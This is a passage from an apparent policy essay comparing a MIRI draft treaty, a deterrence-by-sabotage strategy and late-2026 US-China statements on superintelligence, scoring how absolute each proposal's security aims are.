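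It is unclear what Trump and Xi were discussing. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, they agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In November Trump said they had talked about superintelligence, but he did not define it. If the term now covers all AI, a ban on superintelligence would also apply to ordinary software such as spam filters.

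### How absolute are the proposals?

The table scores the two proposals and the official statements on the four senses in which an aim can be absolute.

| | Level | Priority | Distribution | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | No superintelligence anywhere until it is safe | High, but existing AI and chips stay in use | Equal for the United States and China, with no vote for others | Chips and research for now, with force as a last resort |
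| Deterrence by sabotage | Accepts some risk | Moderate, since AI development continues | All great powers stay vulnerable, but weaker states have less protection | Light control at home, no firm limit on threats abroad |
| Statements of late 2026 | No level given | Low, since nobody has accepted a large cost | Open, since any state's control would do | None agreed |

The draft treaty calls for nearly absolute security, but only against one event, much as the smallpox campaign targeted only one disease. It does not give that security absolute priority over other goals. Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy the world's AI chips, which might give other states a decade or more to react if somebody broke the rules. They decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth losing everything people use those chips for.

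Deterrence by sabotage would spread security among the great powers rather than give it all to one, since each could sabotage the others. A small country that can't sabotage anyone would have to hope that the great powers keep each other in check. But the strategy sets no obvious limit on the means a country may use. Its last stage of escalation includes attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and a government that felt its survival was at stake might get there quickly.

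The treaty scores worst on distribution, which may also be the easiest score to improve. The Council can admit new members, so it could give countries without large AI companies a say over the limits and the use of force, just as developing countries have half the seats on the committee that runs the ozone fund. However, each new member would get a veto, and Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could respond quickly. If Epoch AI's best guess is right and the research ban fails, the limits on computing would have to become ten times stricter every year to have the same effect.
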